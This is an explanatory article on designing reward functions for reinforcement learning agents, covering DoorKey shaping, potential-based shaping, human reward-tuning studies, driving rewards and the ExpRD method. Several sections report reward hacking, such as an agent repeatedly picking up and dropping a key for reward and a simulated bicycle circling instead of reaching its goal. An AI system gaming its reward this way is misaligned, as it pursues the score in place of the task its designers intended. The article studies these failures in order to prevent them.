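# Programmatic reward design: writing reward functions as code from task descriptions, and how much specification work it saves

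## What a reward function is and what it takes to specify one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. Programmatic reward design means writing this rule as readable code, called a reward program, from a description of the task. An engineer may write the code by hand, a search procedure may fill in parts that an engineer left blank, or a language model may write all of it from a sentence or two of English.

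Many reinforcement learning researchers never have to specify a reward function. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most researchers report results on established benchmarks, which come with a reward function, but that the choice of reward becomes a major factor in success or failure when someone builds a system for a real application. How much work a reward program can save depends on what specifying a reward involves, most of which a very small task can illustrate.

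### The DoorKey task

DoorKey is a puzzle from MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds that researchers use to test agents. A wall with a locked door divides a square grid in two. The agent and a key are on one side, and a green goal square is on the other. The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page describes the mission as "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal".

The state is the full situation at one moment, including where the agent stands, which way it faces, where the key is and whether the door is locked. The agent observes only part of this, at most the 7 × 7 squares in front of it. At each step it takes one of seven actions, such as turning, moving forward, picking up an object, dropping it or toggling a door. A policy is the rule for choosing an action based on what the agent observes, and training changes the policy. An episode is one attempt at the task, and it ends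 when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps.

An agent is trained to maximize the discounted return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over an episode. The discount factor γ is usually slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return.

DoorKey comes with a reward function that fits in a few lines:

```python
def sparse_reward(event, step_count, max_steps):
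    if event == "reach_goal":
        return 1 - 0.9 * step_count / max_steps
    return 0
```

This is a sparse reward: it is zero everywhere except at the goal, where it is slightly higher for an agent that arrives early. It states the task well but guides learning badly, because an untrained agent acts almost at random and receives only zeros until it happens to find the key, carry it to the door, open the door and cross to the goal. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the 8 × 8 version for 3,000 episodes with this reward alone, using PPO, a standard learning algorithm. Over the last 100 episodes, the agents reached the goal 2.3% of the time.

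That percentage is a task metric, the score by which people judge finished behaviour. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) defines such a metric as a function J that assigns one number to each policy, so that policies can be ranked. A reward function scores single steps. The two can give conflicting results, as they do in the next example.

### A shaped reward and the key loop

Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards so that the agent learns faster. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Laud and DeJong explained in 2003 that shaping can work by reducing the number of decisions between an action and the next informative reward. In DoorKey, the obvious extra reward is for picking up the key. Suppose an engineer sets that reward at 1 and subtracts 0.2 for dropping the key, to discourage the agent from throwing it away.

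```python
def shaped_reward(event, step_count, max_steps):
    reward = sparse_reward(event, step_count, max_steps)
    if event == "pick_up_key":
        reward += 1
    if event == "drop_key":
        reward -= 0.2
    return reward
```

Picking up the key and dropping it takes two steps and earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The key is then back on the floor, so the agent can do this again. An agent that fetches the key once and walks to the goal earns less than 2, with 1 for the key and less than 1 for the goal. Three rounds of picking up and dropping the key earn 2.4, and fifty rounds, which take 100 steps, earn 40. Discounting at 0.99 shrinks these totals but doesn't change their order. The documentation marks the drop action as unused because the task doesn't require it, but the action still works.

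Reward hacking means earning high reward through behaviour that the designer did not intend. Zhou and Li (2021), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, note that an agent in DoorKey can gain reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key whenever the penalty for dropping it is smaller than the reward for picking it up. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites an earlier example, a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated bicycle earned reward for riding towards a goal and lost nothing for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

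Raising the penalty to 1 would stop the loop, but Zhou and Li warn that a large penalty for closing the door again may teach a partly trained agent to avoid the door altogether. Another fix is to reward the agent for the key only once per episode. The program then needs memory, and the interface of Wang and colleagues provides a small store that lasts until the episode ends. They note that even a one-time bonus can change which route the agent prefers.

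### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem by construction. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses roughly how promising the state is. A step from s to s′ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In DoorKey, let Φ be 1 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. Picking up the key gives a reward of 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Dropping it gives 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1, but this comes one step later, so it adds −0.99 to the return and the total is zero. Holding the key for longer doesn't help, because each step spent holding it gives −0.01 and the discounted sum is still zero.

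The same cancellation happens over any path. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). Only the last potential depends on what the agent does, and *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that it can make the total shaped reward higher for a worse outcome. In its example, an agent can finish in a state worth 0 with potential 1,000 or in a state worth 100 with potential 10, and for most values of γ the total is higher for the state worth 0. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this. DoorKey needs this rule because an agent may well reach the goal, or run out of time, while still holding the key.

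```python
def potential(state):
    return 1 if state.holds_key and not state.episode_over else 0

def shaping(state, next_state, gamma=0.99):
    return gamma * potential(next_state) - potential(state)
```

Given that, the theorem of Ng and colleagues guarantees that the shaped and original rewards have the same optimal policies. This is because shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), which leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. Near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal. No other form of shaping comes with this guarantee unless the designer knows more about how the environment behaves.

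The theorem doesn't cover how fast the agent learns. A bad potential "can slow learning arbitrarily" by steering exploration away from the useful parts of the environment (*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, 2026). Even a potential equal to the true value of each state may not help. Müller and Kudenko (2025) tested one on a 25 × 25 grid in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Agents whose value estimates started at 0 learned quickly, but agents that started at 1 or −1 had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps.

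The DoorKey potential has this kind of flaw. An agent that steps onto the goal with the key in hand receives F = −1 plus a goal reward that is always below 1, so the step that completes the task has a negative total reward. The return over the episode is still correct because the agent received the 0.99 earlier, but a learner that updates from single steps gets a misleading signal when it reaches the goal. Müller and Kudenko show that a learner whose estimates start at zero avoids this problem if the potential just before the goal is below the goal reward. Setting Φ to 0.5 would satisfy this condition for any agent that finishes within the first half of the time limit.

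Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much the choice of potential affects learning. Their main task was LavaCrossing, another MiniGrid puzzle, in which the agent must reach the goal through a single gap in a line of lava, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. They compared two potentials that carry the same guarantee, one based on the shortest walkable path to the goal and the other on straight-line distance. The shortest-path potential produced faster learning than the sparse reward alone. The straight-line potential made no detectable difference to learning speed and more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training.

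The deaths occur because the potentials are negative everywhere except where an episode ends. Halfway along the route, a step into the lava therefore gives a reward of about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. Dying is never the better choice over a whole episode, but an agent early in training has not learned that yet. The researchers also tried a naive bonus that rewards getting closer without penalizing moving away, the same mistake as in the bicycle example. No agent learned the task in 20 runs with this bonus.

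Potential-based shaping preserves what counts as good behaviour under the original reward, so if that reward misstates the task, the shaped reward does too. The theorem's guarantee also does not cover most shaped rewards in use. Wang and colleagues describe hand-chosen bonuses, such as 0.2 for picking up a key, as the usual practice, and the rewards that language models wrote in their experiments have no such guarantee either.

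### The reward design problem

If a reward is a tool for producing behaviour, people can judge it by the behaviour it produces. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a definition. Take an agent with a fixed way of learning, a set of reward functions it could use, a range of environments and a task metric, which they call the fitness function. For each candidate reward r, let the agent learn in those environments and record the history h. The optimal reward is the one with the highest expected score on the metric:

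r* = arg max over r of E[J(h)].

The metric can usually be one of the candidate rewards, and when it is, the best candidate does at least as well as training on the metric directly. It often does better, and it may look little like the metric. Singh, Lewis and colleagues showed this in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, using a 6 × 6 grid with two boxes that could hold food. The metric was how much food the agent ate over its lifetime. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so the agent couldn't raise its score during that time. The best of 54,000 reward functions still gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open, instead of the usual −0.05. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening boxes and was ready when food appeared.

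*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) restates the problem for reward programs. Given the environment's code and a sentence describing the task, the goal is to write reward code that yields the highest-scoring policy when a policy is trained on it. This version scores the trained policy, while the original scores the learner's whole lifetime, including early mistakes. In both versions, a reward can be judged only together with the learner that uses it, so the same program may do well with one algorithm or setting and badly with another.

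### Six parts of specification effort

The definition doesn't specify where the candidate rewards, the metric and the environment's variables come from. People supply much of this, and their work has six parts.

| Part of the work | What it amounts to on DoorKey |
|---|---|
| Describing the task | One sentence: fetch the key, open the door, reach the goal |
| Exposing state variables | Code that reports the agent's position, what it carries and what has just happened |
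| Choosing events and structure | Deciding that picking up and dropping the key matter, and whether the bonus is available once or every time |
| Setting magnitudes | The 1 and the 0.2, or the height of the potential |
| Supplying a task metric | The share of episodes that end at the goal |
| Watching behaviour and correcting | Noticing that the agent juggles the key, and changing the program |

A reward program's environment interface is the set of variables, events and functions it may read. The work of building this interface is easy to overlook. `shaped_reward` looks trivial because other code already supplies the fact that the agent has picked up the key. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a wrapper around the game provides the agent's position, the object it carries, the step count and a plain-English description of events. On a physical robot, getting the corresponding information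 may require cameras and a good deal of software.

Zhou and Li distinguish a reward function's structure from its magnitudes. They argue that people can usually say which events matter and in what order, but find it hard to say how much reward each should give. The key loop supports this, since every event in that program is sensible and only the numbers are wrong. Finding the fault takes further work, because an engineer who watched only the shaped return would have seen it climb to 40 and concluded that training was going well. Seeing the problem requires watching the agent or checking the success rate. Most people design rewards through this cycle of watching and revising. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported manual trial and error.

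### Learning speed and search cost

A good reward program shortens training. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, calls this property informativeness and lists it with invariance and interpretability as properties a designer should want. Informativeness concerns how many steps or episodes the agent needs to learn once the reward program is fixed.

Finding the program also uses environment steps and computation whenever a candidate is tested by training an agent on it, and this search should be counted separately. Wang and colleagues do so. Their final training takes 3,000 episodes, and revising the reward beforehand takes up to three trial runs of 500 episodes each, for a total of up to 4,500. Eureka searches far more widely. For each environment, it makes five independent runs of five rounds, with 16 candidate programs per round, or 400 candidates before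 the final training begins. A person who tunes a reward by hand also uses steps and computation each time they retrain the agent to test a new number, though few people keep count.

A learning curve drawn under the finished reward leaves out the work of finding that reward. Suppose a reward program cuts training from 3,000 episodes to 1,500, but finding it took 1,500 episodes of trial runs. The first use saves no episodes overall. Reusing the program on a larger grid or with a new agent can produce a saving, provided that it still works there. This comparison isn't possible if the sparse reward would never have produced the behaviour, because there is then no successful run under the sparse reward to compare with.

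## Rewards tuned by hand: the Hungry-Thirsty game and self-driving cars

An automatic method for writing rewards competes with people who tune them by trial and error. In a survey reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 22 of 24 practitioners had refined their latest reward function this way, which is the 92% figure that Ma and colleagues cite. The practitioners came from companies and universities, and all had designed a reward function in the previous year. To judge a candidate reward, 18 watched the agent after training and 15 plotted a performance metric.

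The Eureka paper also reports that 89% of designers call their own rewards suboptimal. The survey it cites asked a slightly different question, whether people had seen suboptimal behaviour after training, and let them tick several answers. Four of the 24 respondents ticked "no", so at most 20, or 83%, had seen it. The 89% probably comes from counting ticks instead of people, since 31 of the 35 ticks were for some form of "yes". Seven people reported that their agent had exploited a loophole in the reward.

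### Four numbers to choose

Booth and colleagues also watched experts design a reward for Hungry-Thirsty, a grid game from the 2009 paper in which Singh, Lewis and Barto defined the optimal reward. Food is in one corner of the grid and water in another, with walls between some squares. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. Drinking at the water ends its thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning at each later step. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

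The reward program reads two variables and contains four numbers:

```python
def reward(hungry, thirsty, a, b, c, d):
    if hungry:
        return a if thirsty else b
    return c if thirsty else d
```

This is a linear reward, a weighted sum of four indicators, exactly one of which equals 1 at any step. Setting [a, b, c, d] to [0, 0, 1, 1] gives the agent a reward of 1 for every step it isn't hungry, which reproduces the task metric. Other settings can make learning faster by penalizing hunger or rewarding the agent for drinking.

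The 30 participants were mostly PhD students with experience of reinforcement learning. Each had about an hour to choose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, and could train agents and watch the results during that time. The designers of the ten best agents earned a $10 bonus. The researchers had already done four of the six parts of specification by describing the task, exposing hunger and thirst as variables, fixing the structure of the reward and supplying the metric. The participants only had to set the magnitudes and respond to the results.

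Just over half of them submitted a reward that misstated the task. To check each reward, the researchers computed a near-optimal policy for it and tested whether this policy kept the agent fed for as long as the policy for [0, 0, 1, 1] did. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 16 people (53%) wrote a reward that failed in at least one layout. With a sample of 30, the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 70%.

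One participant submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], despite having said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go". With these rewards, an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but rarely thirsty, so it collects nearly 0.5 per step without ever eating. In the most favourable layout of the 4 × 4 grid, the food is 3 steps from the water. The agent reaches it before getting thirsty 73% of the time, and its trips earn about 0.6 per step, including the way back. In the least favourable layout, the food is 9 steps away, and the agent arrives in time on only 39% of its trips. It then earns about 0.4 per step, less than it would by staying at the water.

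Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by ranking the four states from worst to best, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The agent maximizes total reward, which depends on how long it can remain in each state. A ranking leaves this out, and the same omission causes the key loop in DoorKey.

Almost all the participants (97%) shaped their reward, even though every algorithm on offer could learn from the sparse one. Anyone who entered [0, 0, 1, 1] would have passed the check. The result is therefore better evidence of how people design rewards than of how hard this task is. Designers can't rely on the sparse reward in tasks where the algorithms learn nothing from it.

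### Overfitting a reward to one learner

Trial and error can also overfit a reward to one learning setup (an algorithm, its settings and the environment), a problem that appears only when the learner changes. A reward is overfit to a setup if it beats some other reward there but loses to it over a wider range of setups.

To see how common this is, Booth and colleagues took 5,196 versions of the Hungry-Thirsty reward and trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns a value for every action in every state. They ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 (same order) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). It was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates, so a reward's rank at one setting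 barely predicted its rank at another.

Chance variation between runs also pulls such correlations towards zero, so the researchers repeated the most extreme cases 1,000 times. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], the agent stayed fed for about 47 steps per episode when the discount factor was 0.8 and about 6 when it was 0.99.

Changing the algorithm had similar effects. The researchers trained agents on 107 rewards written by participants, using Q-learning and three neural-network methods: PPO, A2C and DDQN. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN agents stayed fed for 46 steps per episode and A2C agents for almost none. In 30 repeat runs, the gap narrowed to about 28 steps against 3. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain sparse one.

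The study also reports that 15 of the 22 participants whose work allowed the test (68%) overfitted their rewards. The researchers retested every reward each participant had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C at fixed settings instead of the participant's own choice of algorithm. They counted a final reward as overfit if any earlier attempt beat it with any of the three algorithms by a margin equal to four fed steps per episode. This test is easy to fail, which makes the 68% figure weaker than it looks. Some failures were large, though. One participant abandoned a reward that gave 28 fed steps per episode with DDQN and submitted one that gave 0.2.

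Booth and colleagues recommend stating two rewards, one that defines the problem and is used for evaluation, and another that designers may tune to help a particular learning algorithm. Without this separation, a comparison of two algorithms can favour the one the designer used while tuning. The same risk arises in automatic reward search if every candidate reward is tested with a single algorithm.

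### Rewards for self-driving cars

In a real application, the designer also has to decide what the reward should measure. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reviews 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examines ten of them closely, with help from their authors. All eight sets of authors who described how they designed their reward had used trial and error. They started with a weighted sum of terms such as speed and collisions, then changed the weights or the terms until the car drove acceptably. Only one of the ten papers fully specified the problem, including the reward, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. The missing details came from correspondence.

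The review proposes eight sanity checks for a reward. One compares the returns of two drives that any reasonable person would rank in the same order: one in which the car goes well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which it never leaves its parking space.

The reward from the paper that introduced CARLA, a simulator of urban driving, gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 points if the car is fully in the opposite lane, and only 0.00002 points for maximum collision damage. Suppose a car on a 1 km route reaches 60 km/h, then swerves into the other lane and crashes after 500 metres. Its return is

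500 + 0.05 × 60 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501.

The parked car gets 0. An agent that crashes loses the 500 points available on the rest of the route, so training still discourages a competent driver from crashing. But a car that is certain to crash halfway scores more by setting off than by staying parked. Seven of the nine rewards that allow this comparison wrongly rank driving halfway and crashing above staying parked, although one of the seven is for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

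The two remaining rewards do rank the parked car above the crash, so the review asks how much crash risk they tolerate. One of them is for crossing an intersection. Its return is 0.8 for a successful crossing, −1 for never moving and −10.1 for a crash halfway. Driving and staying put have the same expected return when the probability p of success satisfies

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p ≈ 0.83, or about five successful crossings for every crash. As a crossing is roughly 20 metres long, this reward favours driving over staying parked for any car that covers more than about 110 metres per crash. The other reward has its break-even point at about 1 km per crash. The review estimates that drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US go about 2,000 times as far between crashes.

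These returns are rough because they use assumed speeds and route lengths and ignore discounting, but no plausible correction would close gaps this large. A better defence of the small penalties is that a large one could teach an unskilled agent never to move. To avoid this, the review proposes starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car's driving improves, treating the difference as temporary shaping.

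None of this work requires training an agent. Someone needs to write down a few drives, rank them and add up the rewards. The review doesn't measure how many hours or attempts the original designers spent, so it gives a baseline for the quality of hand-tuned rewards but not for the effort of tuning them.

### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

The trajectory alignment coefficient turns this kind of check into a score. A trajectory is the record of what happened in one episode. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person to say which of two trajectories is better, for a set D of pairs, and then compute which one has the higher return under the reward. If the two orders agree on P of the |D| pairs and there are no ties, the coefficient is

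σ = (2P − |D|) / |D|.

It is 1 if they agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half and −1 if they agree on none. This is Kendall's tau again, and the full definition adjusts the denominator for ties.

The paper's example is a driving reward that gives a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10% risk of crashing has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Suppose a person compares four pairs:

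| The person prefers | Returns | Same order? |
|---|---|---|
| A safe trip to staying parked | 10 and 0 | Yes |
| A safe trip to a crash | 10 and −50 | Yes |
| Staying parked to a crash | 0 and −50 | Yes |
| Staying parked to the risky trip | 0 and 4 | No |

Here P = 3 and |D| = 4, so σ = (6 − 4)/4 = 0.5. If the person also ranks the risky trip below the safe one and above the crash, the reward orders both new pairs the same way, and σ rises to 0.67 even though the reward hasn't changed. Scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same pairs. The coefficient also gives every disagreement the same weight, whether it concerns a fatal crash or a slightly late arrival.

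Potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if the trajectories in each pair start from the same state, because it then shifts both returns by the same amount. Computing the coefficient doesn't require training or a known correct reward, which later made it useful for filtering generated rewards in the racing game Gran Turismo 7.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the score helps people choose between rewards. Eleven practitioners saw pairs of Hungry-Thirsty rewards and had to pick the one in each pair that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. Each participant worked under three conditions, so the study compares each person's choices across conditions.

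| What participants saw | Better reward chosen | Mean time | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two rewards only | 65% | 661 s | 3.19 |
| Rewards and coefficient | 93% | 334 s | 1.96 |
| Rewards, coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 393 s | 1.83 |

The improvements in accuracy and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. The times also exclude ranking the trajectories, a new task that the coefficient requires.

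The set-up favoured the coefficient in two ways. The task metric determined both the "expert" ranking and which reward counted as better, so the score carried direct information about the right answer. The choices were also clear-cut, since in 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward were fed for fewer than 2 of the 200 steps on average. This makes the 65% in the first row striking, because practitioners who read only the four numbers often failed to spot a reward that hardly ever leads to eating.

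In a January 2026 follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked people to tune a reward themselves. They used Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. Its reward has eight weights on very different scales. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips by eye, and participants watched 15 of these pairs. Five practitioners then tuned the weights while seeing the return of every trajectory, and six others saw the same returns plus the coefficient. The coefficient summarizes information that the first group also had.

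Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% of the time in the other group. Reported workload was 30% lower with the coefficient. The difference in landings was barely significant (p = 0.042, one-sided), and the 20% is imprecise. Its standard error is also 0.20, which in a group of five means that one designer's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did, so a second successful reward would have doubled the average.

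Tuning was still slow in both groups, averaging 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it. The researchers then fit rewards automatically by training a model to maximize a smooth version of the coefficient over a person's preferences. On Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, the resulting rewards did at least as well as those from the standard method of learning from preferences. With this approach, a person no longer has to set the magnitudes but still has to compare the clips. The researchers also gave participants in the tuning study the eight features ready-made, with pseudocode, and assumed that these features were enough to express the task.

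## Two navigation tasks: the trade-off between an informative reward and a simple one

The people in the tuning studies had to guess which numbers would help an agent learn. A designer who already knows the best behaviour can calculate them instead, and can also work out how few states need a reward. *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method for this called ExpRD, which searches for a reward function that speeds up learning but is nonzero at only a few states. Keeping the number of rewarded states small is meant to make the function easier for people to interpret.

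They tested it on two small navigation tasks. In ROOM, walls divide a 7 × 7 grid into four rooms joined by doorways, and the goal is in the top right corner. Moving right from the goal square earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. No other action earns a reward. One action in ten moves the agent in a direction it didn't choose. LINEK resembles DoorKey without the door. The agent moves along a line and has to pick up a key near the left end before it can earn 10 at the right end. The discount factor is 0.95 in both tasks.

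### What a wrong move costs

A corridor of five states is small enough to solve by hand. The agent can go left or right, and going left from state 1 leaves it where it is. Going right from state 5 earns 10 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, state 5 is worth 10 if the agent acts optimally, state 4 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and each earlier state is worth 0.9 times the next.

The optimality gap of an action is how much worse it is than the best action in the same state. Over the whole future, the gap is V(s) − Q(s, a), where V(s) is the value of acting optimally from state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. Over one step, the gap is the difference between the two actions' immediate rewards.

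| State | Value going right | Value going left first | Gap over the whole future | Gap over one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.56 | 5.90 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.29 | 5.90 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 3 | 8.10 | 6.56 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 4 | 9.00 | 7.29 | 1.71 | 0 |
| 5 | 10.00 | 8.10 | 1.90 | 10 |

Going left is a mistake everywhere, but in states 1 to 4 the immediate reward gives no sign of this. Potential-based shaping can supply the missing signal if the potential is V itself. The reward for a step then becomes

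R(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which is minus the gap. Going right now earns 0 in every state, and going left costs between 0.66 and 1.90. An agent that looks only at the next reward will choose correctly, so there is very little left to learn. The drawback is that all five states now carry a reward. In ROOM, all 49 do.

### The ExpRD calculation

ExpRD looks for a compromise between these two rewards. Its measure of informativeness compares the gap over the whole future with the gap that a learner with a limited horizon would see. Let Δ*(s, a) be the gap over the whole future under the original reward. For a candidate reward R, let Δₕ(s, a) be the gap when only the immediate reward and those of the next h steps count, and the agent acts optimally after its first action. Then

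I(R) = −Σ max(0, Δ*(s, a) − Δₕ(s, a)),

where the sum runs over the chosen horizons, all states and all wrong actions. Only shortfalls count, so the best possible score is 0. Shaping with V achieves it at every horizon.

In the corridor with h = 0, the original reward falls short by the full gap in states 1 to 4, a total of about 5.3. If the designer may add a reward at only one state besides the goal, the best choice is state 4, where a penalty of 1.71 for going left reduces the total to 3.6. Adding states 3, 2 and 1 in turn lowers the total to 2.0, 0.7 and 0. Fewer added rewards are needed with longer horizons. With h = 4, the original reward already has no shortfall, because an agent in state 1 can see the goal reward. The main ROOM experiments combined horizons of 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps.

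ExpRD maximizes I(R) under three constraints. At most B states besides the goal may have a reward, no reward may exceed a fixed size, and every policy that is optimal under the new reward must be optimal under the original one. To guarantee the third constraint, ExpRD requires the whole-future gap of each wrong action to be at least as large as the smallest gap in that state under the original reward.

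This constraint rules out loops like the one in DoorKey. If the designer adds a bonus b for going right from state 3, the agent can collect it, step back from state 4 and collect it again every two steps, which is worth b/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3b. Collecting it once and going on to the goal is worth b + 8.1, so the loop is worth more for any bonus above 1.9. The constraint is stricter than it needs to be, because a bonus of 1 leaves the best policy unchanged, although it shrinks the gap in state 4 from 1.71 to 0.81. If the goal reward is already at its maximum, ExpRD allows such a bonus only if state 4 has a reward too.

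ExpRD chooses the states one at a time. At each step, it tries every remaining state, computes the best reward values for each, and keeps the state that raises the score most. Choosing five states in ROOM means solving about 230 small optimization problems, without any training runs.

### Results in ROOM and LINEK

Devidze's thesis reports how many episodes a Q-learning agent needed in ROOM to reach 95% of the total expected reward, as measured by the original reward function and averaged over 40 runs.

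| Reward function | States with a reward | Informativeness | Episodes to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −0.156 | 20,570 |
| Shaping with V | 49 | 0 | 15 |
| Bonuses set by hand | 6 | −0.112 | Never |
| ExpRD, same states as the bonuses | 6 | −0.107 | 14,252 |
| ExpRD, limit of three states | 4 | −0.084 | 1,514 |
| ExpRD, limit of five states | 6 | −0.071 | 822 |
| ExpRD, no limit | 49 | 0 | 90 |
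| Shaping based on the hand-set bonuses | 49 | −0.080 | 146 |

Adding rewards at five extra states made training 25 times faster. Shaping with the value function V was 55 times faster still, so limiting the number of states with rewards slows training considerably.

The hand-set bonuses gave 1 for the best action and −1 for any other at the four doorways and the centre of one room. Agents trained on them never reached 75% of the expected reward. When ExpRD chose the values for the same states, agents reached 75% after 773 episodes but took about 13,000 more to reach 95%. When ExpRD also chose the states, agents reached 95% after 822 episodes. Doorways are a natural choice, and ExpRD picked them too, but the exact set of states made a large difference. Choosing the structure was therefore harder here than Zhou and Li's argument suggests.

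The informativeness score is only a rough guide to learning speed. Agents took 15 and 90 episodes to learn from the two rewards that score 0. Shaping based on the hand-set bonuses scored slightly worse than ExpRD with five states but needed less than a fifth of the episodes. The bonuses themselves scored better than the original reward, although no agent learned the task from them. The score also doesn't measure whether the best policy has changed, so ExpRD needs the separate constraint.

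In LINEK, the agent's position is continuous, so the researchers first solved a coarse version with 20 positions, each with and without the key. They designed rewards for these 40 states and applied them to the full task. The Q-learning agent learned nothing useful from the original reward, but it learned rapidly with either shaping or ExpRD. With a limit of five states, ExpRD placed a large positive reward on picking up the key. This is safe because the agent can't drop the key, so it can collect the reward only once. The rewards also helped a neural-network agent that used the exact position, though somewhat less, and the guarantee about optimal policies may not hold for that agent.

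### Rewards that follow the learner

ExpRD designs its reward once, without considering what the agent can already do. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) replaces ExpRD's measure of informativeness with one that depends on the agent's current policy. The new method, ExpAdaRD, recalculates the reward during training.

The new measure estimates how much one small update on a candidate reward would improve the agent. In a corridor state where the agent goes right with probability p, it reduces to

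2p²(1 − p)² × gap × r,

multiplied by how often the agent and the optimal policy visit the state. Here r is how much more the candidate reward gives for going right than for going left. In state 4, an agent that picks at random (p = 0.5) gives a value of 0.21r. Once it goes right 99% of the time, the value is 0.0003r, and a reward there is worth almost nothing. The value is just as low for an agent that goes right 1% of the time, although that agent needs the most help. It so rarely tries the right action that rewarding it would barely change the next update.

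The researchers made groups of states share rewards instead of limiting the number of rewarded states. ROOM had ten regions, each with one reward value per action, for 40 values in total. LINEK had five regions taken from a small decision tree. In both tasks, agents learned faster with the adaptive rewards than with the original reward or a fixed ExpRD reward. In ROOM, the advantage was larger for a group of agents that started with different bad habits, such as choosing a wrong action half the time at certain doorways.

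This requires a designer who can see the agent's policy and solve a new optimization problem every few episodes. Devidze and colleagues also warn that a changing reward could make learning unstable. A human reader also has to inspect a long series of reward functions instead of one.

### Short, readable and easy to specify

A reward with few non-zero states is not necessarily easy to specify, as three reward programs for the corridor show.

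```python
def step_penalty(state, action):
    return -1

def no_left(state, action):
    return -2 if action == "left" else 0

def shaped(state, action, next_state):
    return goal_reward(state, action) + 0.9 * V[next_state] - V[state]
```

Each reward function is one line long and uses all five states, so they are equally complex when measured by the number of rewarded states, but writing them takes very different amounts of knowledge. Anyone can write `step_penalty` without knowing where the goal is, as long as the episode ends there. `no_left` encodes the whole solution. It also gets the best possible informativeness score, because a penalty of 2 exceeds every gap in the corridor. Someone has to solve the corridor to fill in the table `V` for `shaped`, even though the code looks generic.

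The step penalty is a useful reward despite its simplicity. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) compares rewards by their action gap, the difference in long-run value between the best action and the second best. In one environment with a discount factor of 0.95, the gap was 0.0485 for a step penalty and 0.0024 for a goal reward. This 20-fold difference is largely a matter of scale, since losing 1 per step until the goal is equivalent to earning 20 at the goal, minus a constant. The penalty also makes exploration more directed by driving the agent away from actions it has already tried. ExpRD's measure does not capture this benefit. With h = 0, it gives the step penalty no credit because every action receives the same penalty.

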